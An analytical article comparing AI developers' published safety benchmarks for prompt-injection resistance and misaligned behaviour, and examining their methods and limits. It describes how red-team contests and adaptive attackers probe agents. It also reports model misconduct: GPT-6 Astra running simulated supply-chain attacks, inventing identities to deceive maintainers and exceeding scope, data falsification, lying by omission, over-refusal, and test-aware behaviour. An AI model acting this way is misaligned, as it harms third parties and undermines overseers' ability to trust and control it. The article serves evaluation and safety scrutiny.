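Fallback had a much larger effect on a separate coding test, in which an automated attacker had learned from earlier Claude models. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 9.26% of the time, compared with 2.68% for Opus 5. The 9.26% almost entirely reflects Opus 4.8, which answered 95% of the requests sent to Fable 5.1 and 57% of those sent to Opus 5. The results therefore don't show that Fable 5.1, Anthropic's more capable model, is easier to attack than Opus 5. None of the 369 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 is immune, since the filters may have removed the most dangerous requests before they reached it.

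The browser test gave a similar result. Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 took over in about 16% of attempts against Fable 5.1, but those attempts accounted for 21 of the 29 successful attacks. Without the breakdown in Anthropic's system card, an outsider would have attributed all 29 to Fable 5.1.

These cases make it harder to interpret OpenAI's safety scores for Claude. OpenAI disclosed its fallback for Fable 5.1 on the health benchmark but does not say whether it used one on the computer-use safety test. If it did, an older model may have taken some of the actions that OpenAI counted against Fable 5.1. If it did not, refusals may have stopped some tasks before anything could go wrong, which could have made Fable 5.1 look safer. The effect may be small, since Anthropic's filters target particular subjects and many computer tasks would not trigger them. OpenAI could resolve this uncertainty by publishing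 the number of refusals and fallbacks for each Claude model.

The table shows what Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed about the rivals' settings alongside three comparisons.

| Setting for rivals | Claude Opus 5, July 2026: prompt injection | Claude Fable 5.1, September 2026: prompt injection | GPT-6 Astra, September 2026: computer-use safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access route | Public endpoints | Public endpoints, as Anthropic understands it | Not stated directly; harness based on tools in the providers' APIs |
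| Reasoning effort | Extended thinking; amount not stated | Extended thinking; amount not stated | "Maximum at any effort"; settings tried not stated |
| System prompt | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Harness | Not stated | Not stated | Same generic harness for all models |
| Safeguards | May or may not have been on | May or may not have been on | OpenAI's product protections off; providers' own safeguards differed |
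| Fallback to another model | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

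## Prompt-injection charts

Claude Opus 4.5 led GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro on the prompt-injection chart in its launch post. It also beat both models in a public competition and in follow-up tests, whose organisers published the results in March 2026, so its lead looks real. The size of the lead is much less certain, because it depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and whether anyone has written attacks for that model specifically. The same problem affects the chart for Claude Opus 5, where Anthropic's lead looks even larger.

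### How the ART benchmark works

The Opus 4.5 scores come from Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming (ART) benchmark. Red teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes the public contest that supplied the attacks. From 8 March to 6 April 2025, almost 2,000 people attacked AI agents running on 22 models, without knowing which model they faced. Each of the 44 scenarios gave the agent a job, simulated tools and rules. In one, the agent was a medical clerk that could open only the current patient's records.

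Participants made about 1.8 million attempts, and more than 60,000 got an agent to break its rules. An automated judge scored the attempts, and participants could appeal to experts at British and American government AI institutes. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored the contest behind the Opus 4.5 chart. The developers included all three companies on the chart: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

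Gray Swan filtered the successful attacks with a stricter judge and kept up to five for each pairing of a model and a scenario, 4,700 in all. According to Anthropic, it used attacks with particularly high transfer rates for the Opus 4.5 tests, which means they had worked on several models. Such attacks make it possible to test a model that didn't exist during the contest. But this selection leaves out attacks that exploit a weakness found in only one model, so a model with unusual weaknesses will look safer than it is.

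The score is the attack success rate at k, the share of scenarios in which at least one of k attempts succeeds. Gray Swan reports it for 1, 10 and 100 attempts. When Zou and colleagues first ran the benchmark on 19 models, a single attempt succeeded in 20% to 60% of scenarios. For most models, at least one of ten attempts succeeded in nearly all scenarios.

Besides prompt injection, ART includes scenarios in which the attacker talks to the agent directly, as in a jailbreak. In the contest, hidden instructions worked in 27.1% of sessions and direct attacks in 5.7%. Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.5 has one chart for hidden instructions and another that combines both kinds of attack. The title of the launch chart, "Susceptibility to prompt-injection style attacks", could describe either, so its scores may include jailbreaks. Anthropic claims the best result on both charts in the card, so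 the ambiguity affects the size of the lead more than who leads.

### The Opus 4.5 scores

The first three columns of scores below come from Willison's description of the launch chart. The last two columns show what the scores would be if every attempt had the same, independent chance of success.

| Model, in thinking mode | k = 1 | k = 10 | k = 100 | Predicted, k = 10 | Predicted, k = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
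| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% | 63.0% | 38.2% | 99.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.3% | 41.9% | 72.4% | 53.1% | over 99.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 8.3% | 51.1% | 85.6% | 58.0% | over 99.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 12.6% | 58.2% | 87.8% | 74.0% | over 99.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.5% | 60.7% | 92.0% | 73.7% | over 99.9% |

How many times safer Opus 4.5 is than Gemini 3 Pro depends on the number of attempts and on whether we compare how often attacks succeed or how often they fail. Gemini 3 Pro's attack success rate is 2.7 times Opus 4.5's at one attempt, 1.8 times at ten and 1.5 times at a hundred. This ratio has to shrink as both rates approach 100%, so its decline doesn't show that Opus 4.5 loses most of its advantage against a persistent attacker. Opus 4.5's relative advantage grows if we instead compare the share of scenarios in which every attempt failed. After one attempt, the two models are nearly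 level, at 95.3% for Opus 4.5 and 87.5% for Gemini 3 Pro. After a hundred, the shares are 37% and 8%, a ratio of more than four to one.

The relevant number of attempts depends on the attack. An attacker who hides an instruction on a web page that thousands of agents will read gets one attempt at each agent, so the score at k = 1 is the closest match. If the attacker can keep emailing the same assistant, they get many attempts, but each one adds to the risk of detection.

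GPT-5.1 is 0.1 points worse than Gemini 3 Pro at one attempt, but 2.5 points better at ten and 4.2 points better at a hundred. Each of the 44 scenarios is worth about 2.3 points, so the gap is about one scenario at ten attempts and two at a hundred, which is too small to rank the two rivals.

Willison focused more on the scores themselves than on the ranking. A single attempt still succeeded about one time in 20 against the best model on the chart, and an attacker given ten attempts succeeded about one time in three. He concluded that developers should keep designing applications assuming that a motivated attacker will find a way to trick the model.

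### Why a hundred attempts add less than expected

If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For Opus 4.5, p is 0.047, so the formula gives about 99% at k = 100, but Gray Swan measured 63.0%.

The main reason is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Extra attempts keep failing in the hard scenarios and add nothing in the easy ones, where the attacker has already succeeded. The formula assumes average difficulty for every scenario, so it overstates how much extra attempts help.

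Opus 4.5's scores are very close to what would result if no attack on the list worked in 37% of scenarios and each attempt had a 7.5% chance of working in the other 63%. One attempt would then succeed 4.7% of the time overall, while ten attempts would succeed in 34% of scenarios and a hundred in 63%. The real scenarios probably don't divide so neatly, since many other mixtures would fit three scores about as well. For the two rivals, the same method predicts about 70% at ten attempts, but Gray Swan measured 58.2% and 60.7%. The scenarios in which they fail must therefore vary more in difficulty.

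In an extreme case from Anthropic's later tests of Opus 5, an automated attacker made 200 attempts in each of 14 scenarios where the model operated a computer's graphical interface. With thinking on, about 15 of the 2,800 attempts (0.54%) succeeded, all in one scenario. The formula would predict success in about 66% of scenarios, but the attacker succeeded in only 7%.

Attempts in the same scenario are also related, because many successful attacks in the contest were close variants of a few templates, and a model that ignores one variant will probably ignore the next. The 4,700 attacks average about 107 per scenario, so a run of a hundred attempts must nearly exhaust the list or repeat attacks. The 63% is therefore close to the most this list can achieve against Opus 4.5. It doesn't show what a person could do with a hundred attempts and time to learn from each failure. In the system card,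 Anthropic says it expects determined attackers to achieve higher rates if they can work on specific weaknesses.

### The change to the IPI benchmark

Anthropic had retired ART by the Opus 5 launch in July 2026. It explained that Claude models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, so the benchmark could no longer distinguish one from the next or usefully compare them with other developers' models. It switched to the Indirect Prompt Injection (IPI) benchmark, which it had developed with Gray Swan, the British and American government AI institutes, and others.

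IPI also began as a contest, in which participants looked for attacks in 28 new scenarios involving coding, software tools and graphical interfaces. In each scenario, the attacker tries to make the agent do something irreversible, such as leak private data, delete files or send money. The benchmark uses 1,130 attacks that transferred well between models, about 40 per scenario. Anthropic charts the attack success rate at 1, 10 and 15 attempts.

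Opus 5 had the lowest attack success rate at 15 attempts, 2.0%. The best model from another developer was Meta's Muse Spark at 16.5%, followed by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0% and GPT-5.5 at 20.8%. The other two GPT-5.6 models, Terra and Luna, had rates of 30.4% and 43.9%. A single attempt against Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, more often than 15 attempts against Opus 5.

Opus 5's lead over the rivals is wide, even allowing for the benchmark's small size. Each of the 28 scenarios is worth about 3.6 points, so Opus 5 leads Muse Spark by the equivalent of about four scenarios. Muse Spark leads Sol by the equivalent of only one, and the two endpoints may have had different safeguards, which makes that lead even weaker evidence of a real difference. Opus 5's lead over Claude Mythos 5, which scored 2.6%, is less than one scenario.

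The change of test also means that Opus 4.5's 33.6% after ten ART attempts can't be compared with Opus 5's 2.0% after 15 IPI attempts, because the scenarios and attacks are different. A buyer can compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8, which scored 5.5% on IPI.

Gemini 3.1 Pro's score isn't comparable with these. The model was a target in the contest, so the benchmark may contain attacks that people developed against it. Opus 5 had no such disadvantage, since it came out months after the contest.

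This disadvantage can be large. In *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) reran 2,679 successful attacks from an earlier contest on every model. Only 2.5% worked on Opus 4.5. But of the attacks that had originally beaten a given Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on that model. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score therefore probably overstates its weakness compared with the other models on Anthropic's chart, though by an unknown amount.

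### Adaptive attacks change the order

ART and IPI are both static benchmarks, meaning every model faces attacks from a fixed list. In an adaptive test, the attacker sees how the model responds and revises the attack. In the recorded talk *Current State of AI Agent Security*, Andy Zou, the first author of the ART paper, argues that static benchmarks create a false sense of security. Anthropic gives the same warning in the Opus 5 card, just after its IPI results.

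The card also reports three adaptive tests, but only for Claude models. The table lists the results of these tests beside the IPI scores. All the Claude results were measured with thinking on and without additional safeguards.

| Model | IPI: scenarios in which an attack succeeded within 15 attempts | Browser: successful attempts | Browser: scenarios, within 10 attempts | Coding: scenarios, within 200 attempts | Computer use: scenarios, within 200 attempts |
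|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% | 3.70% | 11 of 129 (9%) | 13 of 40 (33%) | 1 of 14 (7%) |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 2.6% | 29.7% | 71 of 129 (55%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 31.5% | 81 of 129 (63%) | 23 of 40 (58%) | 7 of 14 (50%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 0.93% | 9 of 129 (7%) | 7 of 40 (18%) | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Muse Spark | 16.5% | No score | No score | No score | No score |
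| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% | No score | No score | No score | No score |

Mythos 5's results show that a good static score guarantees little. On IPI, an attack succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.6% of scenarios. The 29.7% reported for the browser test is the share of individual attempts that succeeded. Counted by scenario, as on IPI, the browser figure is 55%, even though the attacker had only ten attempts per scenario. The difference between the two tests is therefore much larger than the gap between the headline figures.

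Sonnet 5 has the worst IPI score of the four Claude models but the best result in the browser test. Its lead over Opus 5 in that test is clear when measured by attempts but small when measured by scenarios, with nine broken for Sonnet 5 and 11 for Opus 5. In the coding test, Sonnet 5 and Mythos 5 both did better than Opus 5, although Anthropic describes all three models' rates as low and within a narrow range. Opus 5 did best in the computer-use test.

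Adaptation may not be the only reason the order changes. The browser test covers a kind of work that IPI doesn't isolate, and professional attackers wrote its attacks. Anthropic doesn't say which models they practised on. If they practised mainly on Mythos 5 and Opus 4.8, those models would have the same disadvantage on the browser test that Gemini 3.1 Pro had on IPI. The coding test is only partly adaptive, because Gray Swan's automated attacker, Shade, learned on earlier models before Anthropic used it on the new ones.

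An adaptive test can also be too weak. In Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.5 with thinking on, Shade succeeded in 10% of coding scenarios within 200 attempts and in no computer-use scenarios. Both rates are far below the 63.0% that the static ART attacks reached within 100 attempts. The tasks differed, which explains some of the gap, and the ART score may include jailbreaks. But Anthropic treated the computer-use result as a sign that it needed a stronger attacker.

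The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that attackers' success rate had reached zero in 129 browser scenarios. That result was with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on. Without them, attackers succeeded in 11 of the scenarios, so the zero doesn't apply to a browser agent that another company builds on Opus 5.

The missing scores for Muse Spark and Sol limit what buyers can conclude. Mythos 5 was only 0.6 points behind Opus 5 on IPI but did far worse in the browser test, so an IPI score is a poor guide to browser results. Sol might do much worse there than its IPI score suggests, or it might match Sonnet 5. OpenAI's and Google's own materials did little to fill this gap in the spring, when, according to VentureBeat, Anthropic had published prompt-injection results for four kinds of agent work, OpenAI for one and Google for none.

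### The competition that tested the same versions

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues describe is the best outside check on the Opus 4.5 chart, because it involved the same versions of the models and its attackers could adapt. Over three weeks, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers. Participants didn't know which model they were attacking. They could read its reply, revise the attack and try again before asking for a judgement. Success was also harder than in ART, because in nearly all the scenarios an attack counted only if the agent's final reply gave no sign that anything had gone wrong.

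Of the 13 models, Opus 4.5 had the lowest attack success rate, 0.5% of about 12,000 attempts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, 8.5%. GPT-5.1 was added in the second of the two main rounds and had a higher rate than Opus 4.5. Attackers beat Opus 4.5 at least once in 13 of 37 scenarios and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The 0.5% can't be compared directly with Opus 4.5's 4.7% on ART, because participants tried many weak ideas, whereas every ART attack had already worked on some model.

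Gemini 3 Pro was not in the competition, but the researchers included it when they reran the 2,679 successful attacks. The attacks worked 16% of the time on Gemini 3 Pro and 2.5% on Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 therefore remained more resistant than both rivals from its launch chart.

The collection of attacks could have biased the comparison with Gemini 3 Pro in either direction. It included 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and none that participants had developed against Gemini 3 Pro, which put Opus 4.5 at a disadvantage. But it also included 344 that had beaten Gemini 2.5 Pro, and these could have hurt Gemini 3 Pro because the ART contest showed that models from the same developer tend to share weaknesses. Even if all 344 had worked on Gemini 3 Pro, which is unlikely, the remaining attacks would have succeeded about 3.6% of the time. The equivalent figure for Opus 4.5 is at most 2.9%.

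The settings differed from those on Anthropic's chart. Opus 4.5 ran without thinking, which probably made it easier to attack, since Shade's attacks had succeeded more often against it in that mode. The organisers also asked developers to turn off filters on their endpoints, so the results compare the models themselves more directly than Anthropic's later IPI chart does.

The competition was only partly independent of the companies it tested. The UK AI Security Institute and several developers sponsored it, and Gray Swan, which had supplied the launch scores, ran it and wrote the paper. Anthropic proposed the competition and advised on its design and on the text, and some of its employees are co-authors. But OpenAI and Meta employees are also co-authors, and both companies gave feedback on the paper, which ranked Anthropic's model first. The models were anonymous, which made it harder for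 participants to favour one company. The paper is good evidence that Anthropic didn't misreport the order, but it can't rule out a blind spot in Gray Swan's methods, because Gray Swan produced both the launch scores and the competition results.

Attackers' effort was also uneven, with the 50 most active participants accounting for about 88% of the activity. Each attack ran only once per model. Dziemian and colleagues found no clear link between a model's success rate and the number of people who attacked it, and the models' ranking stayed largely stable throughout. These checks make it unlikely that Opus 4.5 ranked first because fewer people attacked it.

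### Tests of later models

Tests of newer versions can show whether a developer's lead lasts, though they can't confirm an old chart. In *LivePI*, Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban (2026) tested successors to all three companies' models from the Opus 4.5 chart. The researchers, at the University of Pennsylvania, list no AI developer among their affiliations and had funding from the Sloan Foundation and the US National Science Foundation. They ran OpenClaw, a software agent that can work with different models, on a real server with working email, chat and file access and a cryptocurrency wallet. They tested each model against the same 169 attacks.

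The counts below follow from the percentages in the paper.

| Model | Successful attacks, all 169 | Group chats, 15 | Everything else, 154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18 (10.7%) | 15 | 3 (1.9%) |
| Kimi K2.5 | 28 (16.6%) | 15 | 13 (8.4%) |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 46 (27.2%) | 15 | 31 (20.1%) |
| GLM-5 | 47 (27.8%) | 15 | 32 (20.8%) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50 (29.6%) | 15 | 35 (22.7%) |

Anthropic's Opus 4.6 came first again. The totals understate its lead, because all 15 group-chat attacks worked on every model. The researchers traced this at least partly to the way OpenClaw handles group messages, so those cases don't show which model is safer. In the remaining cases, attacks succeeded about ten times as often against GPT-5.3-Codex as against Opus 4.6.

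It is unclear whether OpenAI's or Google's model ranks higher, because only four cases separate them overall and their order depends on the channel. Attacks by email worked more often on GPT-5.3-Codex, while attacks through a public web post worked only on Gemini 3.1 Pro. Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese developer Moonshot, did better than both. Neither of Anthropic's two charts appears to include a Moonshot model, and a chart limited to familiar American rivals may leave out the strongest competitor.

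Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their results lack confidence intervals and repeated runs. If the cases were independent, the 16.5-point gap between Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex would have a margin of error of about eight points either way. The true margin is probably wider, because many cases reuse the same template. The researchers used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.3, to judge whether attacks had succeeded, though they also checked emails, transactions and other concrete effects where they could.

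The same researchers cut GPT-5.3-Codex's rate on these attacks from 27.2% to zero by adding a filter and a check on each action before the agent carried it out. Switching to any other model in the study would have lowered the rate less. But they wrote the rules with these attacks in mind, so the rate might not stay at zero against new ones.

The order differs in results that score each stage of an attack separately. Wizwand's leaderboard page *Indirect Prompt Injection Attack Success Evaluation on LLM Behavior Goal-Adjacent* lists five models with results from May 2026. Its column headings are unexplained abbreviations, but the numbers fit a chain of three stages, because each final rate is the product of the earlier ones. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 76% of attacks passed the first stage, 98.7% of those passed the second and 79.1% of those passed the third, or 59.3% overall. For GPT-5.4, the rates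 were 99%, 99% and 44.7%, or 43.8% overall.

If lower rates are safer, Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the five models at the first stage and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was the best overall, so which company looks safer depends on whether a test records only the first stage or only the outcome. Wizwand gives three versions of the overall rate, on which GPT-5.4 leads Sonnet 4.6 by 11 to 16 points. That lead is uncertain, because the percentages suggest about 100 tests per model, which would put the margin of error on the difference at about 14 points. The result is also second-hand, and it doesn't contradict either of Anthropic's charts, since neither compares these two models. GPT-5.5, which appears on the Opus 5 chart, was roughly level with Sonnet 4.6, and Gemini 3.1 had the highest overall rate on all three versions.

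## Charts of misaligned behaviour

In November 2025 Anthropic published a chart on which Claude Opus 4.5 behaved better than named rivals, and OpenAI did the same for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Each company wrote the test it used. This is a bigger problem for misaligned behaviour than for prompt injection, where outsiders supplied many of the attacks and a successful attack usually has a concrete result, such as a leaked file. A test of misaligned behaviour depends more on someone's judgement of what a well-behaved model would have done.

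### How an automated audit works

In the system card for Opus 4.5, Anthropic relies mainly on an automated behavioural audit, in which AI models test another model. Researchers write seed instructions, each describing a situation that might bring out bad behaviour. An auditor model turns each instruction into a conversation by playing the user, writing the system prompt and inventing tools and their results. It can also rewind the conversation to try a different approach. A scoring model then reads the transcript and rates the tested model on traits such as deception or cooperation with misuse.

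In one of these conversations, an early version of Opus 4.5 searched the web for news about interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally. The auditor, playing the search engine, returned invented reports that Anthropic had shut down its interpretability team amid a scandal. The model ignored them and gave the user an upbeat summary based on what it already knew. Anthropic classed this as lying by omission and thinks the likely cause was training against prompt injection, which teaches the model to ignore suspicious tool results. The reports were fake, so a scorer could have credited the model for not believing them. The result depends partly on how the scorer's instructions define deception.

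In the main audit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was both auditor and scorer. Anthropic ran about 600 seed instructions three times on each model. Opus 4.5 improved on Opus 4.1's score for misaligned behaviour by more than 60%. The audit covers only Claude models, and Anthropic says it is specific to them in many ways.

### The Petri comparison for Claude Opus 4.5

Anthropic compared Opus 4.5 with other developers' models using an in-development version of Petri, its open-source audit tool. It ran 362 investigations on each model, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 as auditors. Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 scored every transcript, and the chart shows their average scores with 95% confidence intervals. The rivals included Gemini 3 Pro, though Anthropic names only Claude models when it discusses the results. Anthropic tested a preview of Opus 4.5 and expected the final version to do slightly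 better on some measures.

The chart covers concerning behaviour in general, cooperation with misuse, deception of the user and sycophancy, which means excessive praise or agreement. It also shows how often each model speculated that it was being tested. Anthropic reports that Opus 4.5 consistently led on the safety measures and that usually only Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 came close.

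Three Claude models at the top could mean that Anthropic is better than its competitors at training models to behave well. It could also mean that Anthropic tests for the same failures it trains its models to avoid, while other developers worry more about different ones. Both explanations predict that Claude models of different sizes will all do well, so the chart can't show which is right.

None of the five measures penalises over-refusal. Anthropic found little or no increase in excessive refusals in its main audit. In a separate single-prompt test, however, Opus 4.5 refused harmless requests noticeably more often than other recent Claude models, though still rarely. Extra caution may therefore explain a small part of its lead on misuse, but it wouldn't explain a lead on deception or sycophancy.

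In the alignment section, Anthropic says it "suspects" Opus 4.5 is the best-aligned frontier model by any developer. This wording suits the evidence, because the model's lead over the charted models in simulated conversations gives some reason for the suspicion. In the card's introduction, Anthropic calls the model "likely" the best-aligned in the industry. The Petri comparison alone doesn't justify this stronger wording, because it covers a limited set of rivals and behaviours.

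Anthropic also used its finding of a low rate of misaligned behaviour to assess the risks of release. Once a model can do the work of a junior researcher, Anthropic's policy requires an argument that the model is sufficiently aligned or monitored. Anthropic judged that Opus 4.5 had not reached that level, but added that it could argue for the model's safety at least as strongly as it had for Claude Opus 4. That argument relies on the comparison with Opus 4 rather than with rival models, because a model could misbehave less than every rival and still be too dangerous to release.

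### The computer-use test for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes tests of what models did in realistic workplace applications for email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales, rather than ratings of conversations for several traits. OpenAI made the tasks difficult with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking files or records, and complex permissions. Each task can be completed safely, so a model doesn't have to choose between finishing the work and behaving well.

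The launch post gives scores for rivals, while the card compares only OpenAI's own models. The table shows the share of misaligned outcomes in each set of results, so lower is better.

| Model | Launch post, no added protections | Launch post, with Auto-review | System card, no confirmation policy | System card, with confirmation policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2.4% | 1.8% | 3.4% | 3.0% |
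| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.5% | No score | No score | No score |
| Claude Opus 5 | 11.5% | No score | No score | No score |
| Claude Fable 5 | 18.3% | No score | No score | No score |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22.0% | 4.3% | 18.8% | 8.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | No score | No score | 13.5% | 5.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | No score | No score | 19.7% | 7.2% |

OpenAI describes the tasks in the two documents in similar terms but doesn't state that they are exactly the same. Sol's rate is five and a half times Astra's in the card, compared with nine times in the launch post. If the simpler harness in the launch comparison caused this difference, the setup can change a score by one to three points. A change of that size wouldn't remove Astra's lead of about seven points over Fable 5.1, but it could reverse the order of Fable 5.1 and Opus 5, which are two points apart.

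OpenAI's description of the test in the card doesn't include the number of tasks, the grading method or error bars. Readers can still estimate from the scores how many tasks a reliable ranking would need. If each task counts once and the results are independent, about 85 tasks would be enough to show that Astra's lead over Fable 5.1 isn't due to chance. Distinguishing Fable 5.1 from Opus 5 would take about 1,800 tasks.

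Judging by the card's figures, the test appears large enough for the first of these comparisons. With the confirmation policy, Sol circumvented restrictions in 0.2% of cases, which requires at least 400 runs. OpenAI may have reached that number by repeating a smaller set of tasks, which would make the results less certain. Even so, Astra's first place is unlikely to be due to chance if the launch comparison was of similar size.

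A single rate also combines failures that matter to different customers. Without the confirmation policy, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 6.8% of the relevant cases and leaked data in 4.3%, but it took no destructive actions such as deleting files. The policy cut its unauthorised transactions to 4.3% and left data leaks almost unchanged, at 4.5%. OpenAI gives no such breakdown for the Claude models, so a company that mainly fears leaks can't tell from the launch post whether Astra leaks data less often than they do.

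### When a competitor writes the test

Anthropic wrote the seed instructions for its comparison, and OpenAI built the tasks for its own. Each company was likely to test for the failures it knew best. OpenAI's own model, Sol, came last of the five models in OpenAI's comparison, so the tasks don't automatically favour models trained by OpenAI. Anthropic's chart, however, had three Claude models at the top.

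Sol's bad score could come from how OpenAI chose the tasks. OpenAI doesn't say which models it used to find tasks that provoke bad behaviour. If it kept tasks on which Sol had failed, the benchmark would exaggerate Sol's weakness, as Anthropic's prompt-injection chart probably exaggerated Gemini 3.1 Pro's. This would inflate Astra's improvement over Sol more than its lead over Claude. OpenAI could also have used Sol's failures to guide Astra's training, which would help Astra against every other model.

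Both companies could have trained their models towards their own tests. Anthropic ran its auditor on early versions of Opus 4.5 during training, so it could find and correct problems of the kind it later measured. OpenAI trained Astra to take care with consequential actions and to follow the confirmation policy. Such training is legitimate, since customers want careful models. But if the training scenarios resemble the test more closely than customers' work, the score will overstate how well the model behaves outside the test.

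OpenAI partly answers this concern by separating tests from training. It built two of its alignment tests after Astra finished training. One measures how the model reacts when Auto-review denies a request, and the other measures how it reacts to barriers such as an access-denied message. OpenAI also states that it built no training environments aimed at its honeypot test, in which a model can cheat by attacking a forbidden target planted near its assigned one. None of these three tests includes scores for rival models. OpenAI makes no such statement about training for the workplace tasks, the only test that ranks Astra against Claude.

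Using graders from three developers is a good way for Anthropic to limit the effect of a Claude model favouring other Claude models. If Opus 4.1 scored Claude models a full point too favourably and the other two graders were neutral, the average would move by only a third of a point. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro might also favour models from their own developers, which would put Opus 4.5 at a disadvantage. Anthropic charts only the average, so readers can't see whether the graders ranked the models in the same order. Outside graders also can't correct a bias in the scenarios, because they score only the behaviour the scenarios test.

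Petri is open source, so outsiders can inspect its method, replace its scenarios and test models that Anthropic left out. OpenAI's internal benchmark gives them less access. But outsiders could not exactly repeat the Opus 4.5 chart with the public version available at the time, because Anthropic had used new prompts and seed instructions that were still in development. Another drawback is that any developer can train on public scenarios. An outside group could make the comparison fair by keeping its own scenarios private and running them on every developer's models with the public tool.

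Test awareness could distort either ranking, since a model may behave better when it suspects it is being tested. On the Petri chart, Opus 4.5 speculated about tests somewhat more often than other developers' models, but in fewer than 5% of transcripts. Anthropic also studied the effect of test awareness by suppressing the model's internal representations of being in a test. It concluded that a much less test-aware Opus 4.5 would behave only slightly worse and would still be substantially better than Opus 4.1. This is stronger evidence than a count of the model's remarks about tests, but Anthropic can't normally run the same experiment on a rival's model because it requires access to the model's internals.

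Test awareness is a greater concern for Astra. In simulated coding work inside OpenAI, its reasoning showed test awareness in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for Sol. Astra still had 57% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than Sol when OpenAI looked only at cases where neither model had mentioned a test, which supports the comparison between those two models. OpenAI doesn't report how often Astra or the Claude models showed test awareness in the workplace tasks, so the effect of test awareness on the ranking against rivals is unknown.

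### Independent tests of the charted models

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Astra before its release and found that it attacked forbidden targets more often than earlier OpenAI models. In each run, the model faced a difficult cybersecurity challenge in which earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. AISI used an internal version of Petri in which other models simulated the results of every tool call, so nothing reached the real internet.

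Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reports that Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which corrupts software that other people rely on, in 29.2% of runs. Astra invented identities to deceive developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. Sol completed an attack in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none. AISI had switched off the filters on cyber activity, so these figures exclude a safeguard that customers normally get.

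Help Net Security doesn't give the number of runs behind these percentages. If both models had the same number of runs, the smallest count that fits both percentages is 48 each. Even then, the 23-point gap would exceed its margin of error of about 15 points.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) makes the general claim that Astra is better aligned than its predecessor, Sol, and better at staying within its authorised scope. AISI found the opposite in a situation where staying within scope was the main requirement. OpenAI's measurements may still be correct for the tasks it used, but they don't support that claim in every setting.

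The reported comparison includes no Claude or Gemini model, so the result doesn't contradict Astra's ranking against rivals. Claude Opus 5 might have attacked in half the runs or in none. The behaviour also differs from the workplace mistakes on OpenAI's chart, since an agent can be careful with a customer's email and still break rules to solve a hacking challenge.

OpenAI's honeypot test based on the Hugging Face attack is much closer to AISI's test, yet it put Astra and Sol in the opposite order. Its forbidden targets were two services close to the assigned task, whereas AISI's were open-source projects on a simulated internet. OpenAI warns that its result is limited evidence about other tasks. Moving the forbidden target may be enough to reverse the order of Astra and Sol, so a lead over Claude on office tasks is weak evidence of a lead elsewhere.

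Differences in skill may explain part of AISI's result. A model must be good at hacking to complete a supply-chain attack, so a weaker model could try as often and fail. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that on a separate AISI hacking test, GPT-6 Astra solved every run it finished and Sol solved none. Astra's higher rate still matters to the owners of the software under attack, but it doesn't prove that Astra is more inclined than Sol to break rules, or that GPT-5.5 behaves well because it scored zero.

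The wording of the instructions also had a large effect. In results that AISI supplied for the system card, Astra showed the behaviour in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more clearly ruled it out. The 12% is well below the later 29.2%, so AISI may have changed the scenarios or the way it counted attacks. Astra often asked for permission first, which Sol and GPT-5.5 never did. It sometimes went ahead after an automated reply, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated.

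Astra also often considered that its surroundings might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly recognised a simulation, the results would be weaker evidence of how it would behave in the real world. AISI doesn't dismiss the results, because in earlier incidents models acted outside their scope after wrongly calling parts of a real environment simulated.

In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, an article for the security company Socket, Gooding criticises OpenAI for leaving independent findings like these out of the launch announcement. OpenAI did publish AISI's early results in the system card on the same day. Readers who saw only the launch post learned that Astra never went beyond its authorised target in OpenAI's test, but not that it did in AISI's test.

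Another outside test supports OpenAI's comparison of Astra with Sol. Apollo Research, which studies deception by AI models, gave both models a simulated research task and checked whether they falsified data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%) and Sol in 36 of 100. But Apollo cautioned that its tests gave little evidence either way about Astra's alignment in general. Apollo had only three days, and Astra showed awareness that it was being tested in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on how much it reasoned.

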